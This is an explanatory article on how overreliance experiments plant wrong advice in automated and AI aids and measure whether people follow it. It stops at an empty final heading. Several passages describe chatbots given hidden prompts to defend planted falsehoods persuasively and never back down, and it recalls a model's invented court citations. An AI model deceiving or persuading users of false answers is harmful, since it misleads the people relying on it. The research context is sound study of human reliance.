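# Planted Aid Errors and the Timing of Advice in Experiments on Overreliance

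## What is overreliance, and why does an experiment need wrong advice to see it?

Overreliance means following an automated aid when the aid is wrong and the person could have done better without it. An aid is any automated system that advises, warns or decides for a person, such as a cockpit monitor that announces faults, prescribing software that flags dangerous drugs, or a chatbot that answers legal questions. Psychologists ran flight-simulator experiments on overreliance in the 1990s, and studies of people deciding with AI advice multiplied from about 2020. In the usual experiment, people do a task with an aid that is wrong some of the time, and the researchers count how often they go along with its errors. The researchers therefore have to arrange for the aid to be wrong, and how they do this affects the count.

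Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all produced by a language model. The paper treats overreliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. Lawyers who think little of chatbots still overrely if they paste in the citations unchecked, and lawyers who admire chatbots can avoid overreliance by looking up every case.

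Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects the aid's advice when it is right and their own answer is wrong. It must be considered too, because anyone can eliminate overreliance by ignoring the aid altogether, but they then lose the benefit of its correct advice.

Research on automation has two older terms for how people come to make these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is monitoring an aid less than its reliability warrants, and so noticing its failures late or not at all. The terms overlap a good deal. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments to that date, treats them as different manifestations of related phenomena in which attention is central, and reports that both appear in experts as well as novices. *What is Wrong With Automation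 Bias?* separates a weak form of automation bias, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The weak form is close to complacency. Researchers cannot tell from an error count alone which form produced the errors.

The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, such as withdrawing a safe drug because the software flagged it. An omission error is failing to act because the aid wrongly gave no warning, such as prescribing a dangerous drug because no alert appeared.

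### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose an aid advises on ten yes-or-no questions and is right on eight of them. Three people use it.

| Participant | Right advice followed (of 8) | Wrong advice followed (of 2) | Total agreement with the aid | Correct answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

A and B have identical records on the eight questions with right advice. A may have worked out every answer alone while B pressed "agree" without reading, but both approaches lead to the same answers when the advice is right. If the aid had been right all ten times, no analysis of the answers could have told A and B apart. Their answers differ only on the two wrong-advice trials, where the aid's output is incorrect, and they differ on both.

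The total number of agreements can also mislead. A and C each agreed with the aid eight times, yet A answered everything correctly and C accepted both of the aid's errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight of the studies reported the rate of agreement. The reviewers point out that this rate does not show whether the advice was right when people agreed with it.

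Real participants produce the same confusion. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on three trials in four, and the researchers varied how the interface presented it. Participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time in one condition and 77.4% in another, which looks like progress until one turns to the wrong advice. They followed that 56.2% of the time in the first condition and 64.6% in the other. Overall agreement therefore went from about 65% to about 74%, and people were no better at telling good advice from bad. (The study could not detect a difference between conditions on the wrong-advice trials taken alone, but those were only a quarter of the data.)

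Reliance on chatbots is harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that measures such as agreement presume an answer is either right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's reply may be partly right and partly wrong, and a user may adopt only part of it. They still propose, as one measure, plotting how often people rely on a model against how often it is correct, using controlled studies with planted errors. Planted errors are wrong advice that the researcher wrote, scripted or induced.

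### The flight-simulator experiment

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first to directly compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the full method in the project's final report to NASA, in *Automation*.

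Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, another whenever one of four gauges ran into its red zone, and a reset button if three gauges went red together. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. There were 100 such events over the eight flights.

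Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had a monitoring aid that displayed instructions for responding to events. The instructions were right on 88 of the 100 events. On six events the aid displayed nothing, although the map or the gauges called for a response. On the remaining six it displayed an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted.

The researchers truthfully told the students with the aid beforehand that it could miss events and give faulty directions, and that their other instruments were always accurate. The students therefore knew enough to decide which to believe when the aid and a gauge disagreed. On average, they also underestimated the accuracy of the aid's directions, putting it at about 82% when asked afterwards, when it was really 94%.

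| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid displayed nothing (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | no figure |
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The second group supplies the unaided baseline, meaning how well comparable people do on the same cases without the aid. Without this comparison, the events might simply have been hard for anybody to spot. The gap of 38 percentage points between the groups is the part of the failure that the aid caused.

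The aid also helped when it was right. Students who had it responded correctly to 11 more of those 88 events than students without it, and they did better over the whole session. They might not have done better overall with a less reliable aid, so this result depends on the researchers' choice to make the aid right on 88 events and wrong on 12.

The rates that Aviation Today took from the published article (65% for wrong directions followed, 41% and 3% for missed events) match the NASA report's averages divided by six. The report does contain one error. Its discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Perhaps the 65% was copied by mistake from the rate for wrong directions.

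The scoring counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button. This may partly explain why students without the aid scored 97% on those six events and only 82% on the 88 others. The comparison between the groups is still valid because the same rule applied to both, but the 97% probably overstates how well unaided students watched their instruments.

The overall totals are odder, because they match their parts for only one group. For the students with the aid, 83.03 correct responses on the ordinary events, 3.56 on the unannounced ones and 2.08 on those with wrong directions add up to the reported 88.67. For the students without it, 71.85 and 5.82 add up to 77.67, which is six short of the reported total. The numbers match only if these students received full marks on the six events where the other group saw wrong directions. Leaving those six events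 out for both groups increases the aid's advantage from five correct responses to about nine.

### The missing comparison for wrong directions

That automatic credit points to a gap in the design. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions. Nine of the 39 whose responses Skitka analysed followed all six, and one followed none. The experiment has no comparison figure for students without the aid, because Skitka reasoned that commission errors are logically possible only where there is an aid to obey. That is strictly true, since nobody can follow a direction that never appeared. But a student can press the same wrong button unprompted, by misreading a gauge while chasing a target with a joystick. The 3.92 includes any such slips, and no one counted how often they happen.

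Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe for nine hypothetical patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. The prescribing software flagged the dangerous drug for some patients, but for others it missed that drug and flagged a safe one. For the remaining patients it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking.

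With no alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases and left out the safe comparison drug in 7.4%. With wrong alerts, the rates were 77.8% and 64.3%. The faulty software therefore added about 57 points to commission errors (leaving out the safe drug) and about 29 to omission errors (prescribing the dangerous one), even though omission errors had the higher raw rate. Much of the apparent overreliance on the absence of an alert was due to the difficulty of the task, which these students often failed without any software.

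If unprompted slips were as rare in the flight simulator as in the prescribing task, the aid caused nearly all of the 3.92. That seems likely, because the gauges were in plain view and stayed in their normal range most of the time. But the rate of unprompted slips in the simulator is still a guess, which scoring a few more events in the unaided group would have settled.

The baseline also affects what counts as overreliance. Suppose a person would have given a wrong answer alone, sees the same wrong answer from an aid, and keeps it. Raees and Papangelis found researchers divided on this case. Ten of their 22 studies used a traditional view, which counts it as overreliance because the person accepted bad advice. Another ten used a newer view, which excludes it because the advice changed nothing. The definition at the head of this section matches the newer view, as it requires that the person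 could have done better without the aid. Researchers can test this by having people answer before they see the advice, or by having comparable people do the same cases with no aid.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a recent version of the second method, applied case by case. Suppose that on one case 60% of the unaided group disagree with the aid's wrong answer, but only 40% of the aided group do. The advice removed 20 of the 60 points of disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is one third. The raw rate at which the aided group gave the wrong answer would be 60%, nearly twice as high. The method gives a net figure, so people whom the advice puts off cancel out people whom it persuades. Also, where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the aid, the researchers entered an acceptance rate of zero, which lowers the average even though such a case gives no information about acceptance.

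A baseline cannot correct for every design choice, though. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick scripted the aid's errors instead of waiting for real software to fail, and put them on events that students could check against a reliable gauge. They included twelve errors in 100 events and rotated the flights through twelve different orders, in case an early error changed how students treated a later message. The aid's message appeared during the event, so no student committed to an answer before seeing it. Anyone running such an experiment has to make these choices, and a different choice on any of them might have given a figure other than 3.92.

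## How do researchers make an aid give wrong advice?

Researchers can script an aid's errors in advance, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did. They can also let a program choose the trials on which a simulated aid errs, give a live chatbot hidden instructions to defend wrong answers, or edit mistakes into a real model's output. All of these methods produce planted errors, as opposed to the natural errors that a working system makes by itself.

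Methods vary a lot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI and lists how the errors arose in each. Some researchers mixed false chatbot answers with correct ones in a quiz, others gave consultants tasks that were beyond the AI's abilities, and others let members of the public ask real models about medical scenarios and studied whatever errors the models made. Differences in overreliance rates across such studies can therefore reflect the kind of error as well as the kind of people tested.

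### Scripts and simulated aids

Researchers can script the aid's advice in advance. They collect cases with known answers, write advice for each, make some of it wrong, and have a program display it at the right moment. Every participant reads the same words, so differences in wording cannot explain why one group followed the errors more than another. The researchers also know exactly how many errors each person saw, and another laboratory can rerun the script years later.

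A researcher can also fix only the aid's accuracy, not which cases have errors. The program then stores the right answer to every case and randomly picks, separately for each participant, the cases on which it will display a wrong one. If there are 20 cases and the aid should be right on 75% of them, the program could give each case its own 25% chance of an error. Participants would then see five errors on average, but about 9% would see two or fewer and about 10% would see eight or more, so some would in effect be using a much more accurate aid than others. Picking exactly five cases at random for each participant avoids this.

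Researchers also call a simulated aid a Wizard of Oz, a name that fits best when a hidden person types the replies. Unlike a script, this operator can respond to any question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether participants would notice that a person is typing. In one experiment, people discussed reasoning questions with "an advisor", who was either another participant or the language model GPT-5. Of those with a human advisor, 53% thought it was an AI, so an operator might well pass for a machine. But the humans' messages were about a quarter as long as the model's and arrived at about a fifth of the speed per character. Participants ended up with the human advisor's answer 65% of the time and with the model's 83% of the time. An experiment whose operator types freely would therefore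 probably underestimate how far people follow a real chatbot.

A very short script of wrong advice can understate overreliance. Jones and colleagues had 420 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then gave them advice on five of the questions. About half of the students discussed each of the five with a chatbot. The others saw a single line that named the supposedly correct answer and gave no reasons. The fifth piece of advice was always wrong, and it concerned the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. After this advice, 42% of the students who talked with the chatbot switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line.

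Students also had more to judge by in the conversation. On the first four questions, students who never learned the right answers switched to the chatbot's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, counting only questions on which they had disagreed with it. After the single line, the figures were 25% and 32%. Each student's advice was either always right or always wrong on these four questions, so its track record may explain part of the difference. Still, experiments with one-line advice seem to miss both how persuasive a chatbot is and how much its reasoning helps people spot a wrong answer.

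### Hidden instructions to a live chatbot

Researchers can choose what a live chatbot gets wrong while still letting participants ask it whatever they like. They write the wrong answer into the system prompt, a set of instructions that participants do not see, and instruct the model to support it. They put the chat window inside the survey and save the transcripts.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments run this way. In Study 1, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

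Of the 359 participants, 121 worked without help. The other 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the survey and could use it or ignore it on each puzzle. Hidden prompts made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

| Study 1 | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which participants consulted it | no figure | 54.4% | 52.8% |
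| Advice followed, when consulted | no figure | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Puzzles solved, over all trials | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

When the assistant was wrong, people who consulted it adopted its answer about four times in five. Compared with the unaided group, the group with the assistant solved 25 percentage points more of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 14 points fewer when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although the assistant was set to be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Payment and feedback in their third experiment weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

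The 79.8% covers only the trials on which participants chose to consult the assistant. Over all trials on which a wrong answer was available in the chat window, participants adopted it on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798). Participants with more trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and also followed its wrong answers more often. The 79.8% therefore overrepresents the people most inclined to believe the assistant, and researchers who showed everyone the same advice might find a lower rate.

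The rate also overstates the harm. The assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and the unaided group got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many people who followed the assistant would probably have made the same mistake alone. If the assistant had no effect on trials where nobody consulted it, the whole 14.3-point loss in accuracy arose on the 52.8% of trials with a consultation, and the loss on those trials averaged roughly 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

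We can check the supposition against the table. If everybody who rejected a wrong answer then solved the puzzle, people who did not consult the assistant must have solved about 44% of theirs to bring the overall figure to 31.5%. If a quarter of those who rejected a wrong answer still got the puzzle wrong, as roughly happened across the three experiments, the 44% rises to about 50%. The unaided group's 45.8% falls between the two, so people who did not consult the assistant seem to have done about as well as people who had none.

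### When the model does not keep to its instructions

A chatbot may abandon the wrong answer that a hidden prompt tells it to give. Jones and colleagues instructed theirs to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to state falsehoods, and explained in the prompt that participants had consented to temporary deception, but it still sometimes gave up its assigned answer when a participant objected. For their last experiment, they dropped the six questions on which this happened most. The remaining questions are those on which a wrong answer is easiest to defend, which probably raises the measured reliance. Dropping individual conversations would have been worse, because it would have removed the participants who argued best.

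A stricter prompt can prevent such concessions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people do three tasks with a chat tool built on GPT-4. In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers scrambled the experts' ranking and had the model defend the result with false reasons, for example that matches are vital on the moon because oxygen is limited. In the second, participants summarised a scientific article. The researchers put 11 altered facts in the prompt and instructed the model to stick to them if challenged. In the third, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the researchers planted 20 checkable falsehoods, such as wrong admission prices.

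A real assistant will sometimes back down when a user objects, as the chatbot did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Instructing a model never to back down removes one way people catch errors in ordinary use. Instructing it to persuade also makes the experiment less like ordinary use, since a model that is simply mistaken has not been told to persuade the user.

Participants may also suspect that the aid was set up to mislead them. Jones and colleagues studied students whose chatbot had been wrong on the first four questions, and who had learned this after each one. Asked why the chatbot had said incorrect things, the students rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the likelihood that somebody had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They could not tell whether the errors were intended, which suggests that prompted errors look much like ordinary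 ones. But participants who suspect a trick may behave differently from people using an aid at work.

Researchers who rely on a commercial model also risk losing access to it. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments, but OpenAI retired it before the fourth, so they switched to GPT-5. Nobody can now repeat the earlier experiments with the same model.

### Errors edited into real output

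Researchers can keep a model's style and avoid the risks of a live conversation by running the model once, saving its output, changing part of it, and showing every participant the edited version.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. When participants clicked a button marked "AI Assist Me", they received a plan and a draft that the researchers had set in advance. Three of the five plans contained an error: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. The researchers took these types from earlier work on how language models fail and tried to make each error plausible for a model. They also carried each error into the draft so that participants couldn't catch it by comparing the draft with the plan, though they acknowledge that the two can disagree in real products. Each type of error appeared in only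 one task, so if people miss one type more often than another, the reason could be the type of error or the task.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which researchers edited the advice that an AI model gave to physicians. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians had access to the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

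Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group with unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

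If these scores average all six vignettes, the 14-point loss understates the effect of the errors, because half of the vignettes in the flawed group had good advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, the loss on the flawed vignettes averaged about 28 points. But a physician who spotted an error might have stopped trusting the good advice and done worse on those three, or might have started checking everything and done better.

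A larger uncertainty comes from the comparison group. Every physician in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had AI advice, so the 14-point difference compares flawed advice with good advice. Study 1 by Shaw and Nave shows how much this matters. Comparing only right advice with wrong advice would have given an effect of about 40 points (71.0 minus 31.5). Their unaided group shows that 25 of those points were the benefit of right advice, and only 14 were harm from wrong advice. The physician trial shows that planted errors made the physicians less accurate than good advice did, despite their training. It cannot show whether they did worse than they would have with no AI, and so whether they overrelied.

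### Errors that a model makes by itself

Researchers can use natural errors by running a working model on many cases and showing participants the answers it got wrong. This avoids any doubt about whether a real system would make such mistakes.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions about small visual details in films because their model (Step 3.5 Flash) got almost all of them wrong. Participants could answer or decline. In the first study they could query the live model, and about 10% of requests failed, possibly because of overload. In a second study the researchers generated three wrong answers to each question in advance and showed one at random to anyone who asked.

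The live model and the stored answers gave similar results. With the live model, people declined to answer 6% of the questions, against 36% for people without AI. With the stored answers, they declined 3%, against 44% for people without AI. Storing a model's answers therefore seems to give researchers most of the control of a script while still using mistakes the model made itself.

In two later studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants with no money at stake asked the AI for advice on about nine questions in ten, compared with just over half of the trials in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Perhaps people ask more when they have no way to work out an answer. If so, the rate of following advice "when consulted" covers nearly every question in the first case and a self-selected half of the trials in the second.

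Natural errors can disappear as models improve. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their questions on three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

Natural errors can also be scarce. If participants use a model that is right 19 times in 20, someone who asks 20 questions gets one wrong answer on average, and about 36% of participants get none. Researchers then have to recruit many more people or select cases the model gets wrong, and selecting those cases makes the model look much worse than it is.

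Researchers cannot tell from a model's accuracy in testing what advice people received. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Some of the failure came from the exchange between the person and the model. Researchers who let participants converse freely need to read the transcripts to find out in which trials the model gave wrong advice.

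### What makes a planted error comparable to a natural one?

The size of an error affects how many people notice it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and its reasons for each quality, marked how much they agreed with the score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones at least two points away. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy", but did not tell them about the planted scores.

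The raters disagreed with 29% of planted scores when the error was two points, 41% when it was three, and 55% when it was four. They also disagreed with 10% of the system's correct scores. Researchers who planted only four-point errors would therefore report almost twice as much vigilance as researchers who planted only two-point errors. The system's own scores fell within one point of the reference score in 92% of cases, so the planted errors represent only its rare large errors.

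Noticing an error also had little to do with changing a rating. The raters revised 21% of their ratings where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Of the revisions on planted errors, 17% moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 out of 312 ratings. The raters failed to flag 56% of the planted errors, but they moved their own ratings towards the wrong score less than 4% of the time. Either figure could be reported as a rate of overreliance. The raters had written down their own scores before they saw the system's, which probably helped them keep to their original ratings.

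Participants can only catch an error if they have the information to do so. In the flight simulator the gauges showed when the aid was wrong, and a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. But someone who has forgotten a film can't check advice about one of its details. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted scores because the experts did not clearly agree or because nobody could check the score from the video alone. This screening is fair to the raters, but it makes planted errors easier to catch than natural ones, which are not screened. In one biology video the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system caught this mistake, but all twelve raters missed it. If the system had made a similar mistake, they would probably have missed that too.

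The explanation attached to an error can make it harder to catch. Drawing on an experiment by Kim and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on the wrong ones. A researcher who writes a wrong answer with a tidy, consistent explanation removes contradictions that might have warned people about a natural error. Such planted errors can therefore be harder to catch than natural ones, while large, checkable planted errors can be easier to catch.

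The best way to find out which applies is to show the same people both planted and natural errors. Dong and colleagues could have tried this. For six of the scores they left unaltered, the system's own score was more than one point from the reference, but they excluded those six from the analysis. Twelve people had judged each one, which would have given 72 judgements of natural errors to compare with the 312 of planted ones.

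## Which cases should carry the wrong advice?

People who follow wrong advice have not always overrelied. Before researchers count a trial as overreliance, they need to establish the right answer, have grounds to believe the participant could have reached it, and determine that deferring was a mistake given what the participant knew. These conditions held in Skitka's flight simulator, where students could check the aid against gauges they knew to be accurate. Whether they hold is often less clear in experiments with AI advice, usually because of the cases the researchers chose.

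### What must be true of a case?

When the right answer is a matter of judgement, experts should set it without seeing the aid's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Three car experts set the right answer for each listing without seeing the AI's advice or the sales site's own price rating. Seeing the AI's advice might have swayed them too, and led them to record some of its errors as right answers.

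The participant must also have had some way of getting the answer right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected the wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted it (who were presumably right when the second answer shown was correct). Although the 61% rate looks like serious overreliance, most people had little accuracy to lose by following the model, since they would probably have been wrong anyway.

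One strict rule is to count only the trials that participants had already answered correctly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied this rule to teams answering questions with AI help and found that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. The rule leaves out anyone who would have found the answer with a little more thought, so it probably undercounts overreliance.

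It is harder to say whether deferring was a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, most researchers would record overreliance. Yet over 100,000 questions the AI would make about one mistake and the person about 40,000. Fok and Weld call the usual scoring "outcome-graded" because it depends on whether the advice was right. They prefer "strategy-graded" scoring, under which people should defer whenever they can expect the aid to do better than they would.

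Under strategy-graded scoring, using an accurate aid without checking can still count against someone, because what people should expect from the aid depends on the information in front of them. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, where experienced photographers know to override it. Likewise, a student in the flight simulator had good reason to trust the aid in general, but not to trust it over a gauge in plain view.

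### The trouble with hard cases

A model's natural errors often fall on cases that people also find hard, so participants can appear to overrely on the model even when they ignore it. Suppose that people working alone get 80% of easy yes-or-no cases right and 45% of hard ones, and that a model gets the easy cases right and the hard ones wrong. Participants who ignore the model will still agree with its right advice 80% of the time, and with its wrong advice 55% of the time because they make the same mistakes. If the researcher instead matches the two sets of cases so that people working alone get 65% of each right, these participants will agree with 65% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice. Researchers still need an unaided baseline after matching, because the aid did not cause that 35% agreement.

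Very easy cases avoid this problem. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of dark and light cells, and made almost no errors except on the one type of image where the AI's advice was biased. On that type, people with the AI made more errors than people without it, so the advice must have misled them. But few people would want an aid for a task they can do almost perfectly.

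For this reason some researchers choose hard cases on purpose. To give participants a reason to look at the AI's answer, one study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) drew partly on visual puzzles that most people in an earlier study had failed. It used ten puzzles, six that the model had solved and four that it had failed, and left the model's answers unaltered. But someone who accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle that most people fail would probably have failed it alone.

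Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on how difficult the cases are. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI that was wrong on six of 30 test mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy and medium ones. This makes sense if the explanation is a path drawn through the maze, since tracing it is much faster than solving a hard maze but saves little time on an easy one. A researcher who tested only the easier mazes would have concluded that explanations don't reduce overreliance.

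### Pretesting, matching and rotation

Researchers can measure difficulty beforehand by giving the candidate cases to people who have no aid. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) recruited ten people to answer 30 reasoning questions each, kept the six who passed all the attention checks, and used the number of correct answers to build two batches of similar difficulty. Six people are too few to estimate the difficulty of any one question well. If three of six solve it, the share of the wider population who could solve it might be anywhere from about 12% to 88% (the exact 95% interval). Batch averages are more reliable, but cases that looked equally hard by luck will still differ in difficulty in the main experiment. Several dozen people per case would be much safer.

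Matching then means choosing right-advice and wrong-advice cases that unaided people find about equally hard. Researchers often match on other features too. The used-car experiment drew on a pool of 64 listings, divided into four groups by whether the price was reasonable and whether the AI's separate readings of the photographs and the specifications agreed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the listings in each group. Each participant saw four listings from each group.

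That balancing still left large differences between listings. In the study's statistical model, a listing one standard deviation easier than average had about 2.5 times the odds of a correct decision. If the average listing had a 64% chance of a correct decision, this one would have about 82%, and one that was one standard deviation harder would have about 41%. Wrong advice on a quarter of the listings explains some of the variance between them, but by a rough estimate more than half has other causes. Differences between participants were practically zero, so the chance of a correct decision depended far more on the listing than on the person judging it.

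Rotation controls for difficulty more thoroughly. The researcher writes both right and wrong advice for every case and varies which cases carry the wrong advice from one participant to the next. With 20 cases and four errors per participant, five versions are enough for every case to carry the error in exactly one version. The researcher can then compare people who saw right and wrong advice on the same case, which holds difficulty constant. Shaw and Nave achieved much the same by choosing at random whether their assistant would be right or wrong on each puzzle.

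Rotation requires a believable wrong answer for every case, including easy cases that a real model would seldom get wrong. Errors on easy cases may also put people off the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that errors on easy tasks would do this more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Natural errors are difficult to rotate because the model's answer to each case is already either right or wrong. But models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a researcher could sometimes collect both a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

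### A benchmark for deferring well

It also helps to choose cases on which people and the aid make different mistakes. If the aid is better than people on every kind of case, people should always follow it, and an experiment can't show whether they know when not to. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this problem in an earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Even an ideal decision-maker, who saw the person's judgement and the AI's and always made the best choice between them, would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI.

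Guo and colleagues use this ideal decision-maker as a benchmark. They look at disagreements between the person and the AI, and define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker takes the AI's side:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

By this definition, people overrely if their γ is higher than the ideal decision-maker's. But people with the right γ can still follow the AI in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues measure the loss from each problem separately.

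In a hypothetical example, a person uses an aid to decide whether photographs contain animals and disagrees with it on 100 photographs. Since the only possible answers are yes and no, either the person or the aid is right each time.

| Photographs | Disagreements | Aid right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken by day | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Taken at night | 40 | 12 | 28 |

Always following the aid gives 60 correct answers and never following it gives 40. Guo and colleagues call the higher score, 60, the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid in the 60 daytime cases and not in the 40 night cases, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers. This score is the rational benchmark. The ideal reliance level is therefore 60%, and the most anyone can gain from using both sources is 76 − 60 = 16 correct answers.

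If the person follows the aid in 80% of disagreements, day and night alike, they get 56 right on average, which is worse than always following the aid. To find out why, Guo and colleagues would compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who must also follow the aid in 80% of disagreements. This decision-maker would follow it on all 60 daytime photographs and 20 of the night ones, and get 68 right. The person falls 20 answers short of the best possible score of 76. Eight of those are lost by following the aid too often (76 − 68), and 12 by following it on the wrong photographs (68 − 56). Dividing each by the possible gain of 16 gives a "reliance loss" of 0.5 and a "discrimination loss" of 0.75.

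The aid is wrong on 40 of the 100 photographs, and the person follows it on 32 of those, so the usual count of overreliance is 80%. But the ideal decision-maker also follows the wrong advice on 12 of the 40, or 30%, because nothing in those daytime photographs reveals that the aid is wrong. If the researcher had used only daytime photographs, the ideal decision-maker would have followed every piece of wrong advice. The choice of cases therefore determines how much of the measured overreliance anyone could have avoided.

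Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI was would therefore not have helped much, but helping them recognise its bad answers might have.

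The benchmark requires the person's own answer as well as the final one. It also assumes that people choose between their answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price. The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every question is different, because a calculation based on the observed results gives the ideal decision-maker knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues used that calculation for their main results, but reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

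### Film questions chosen to defeat the AI

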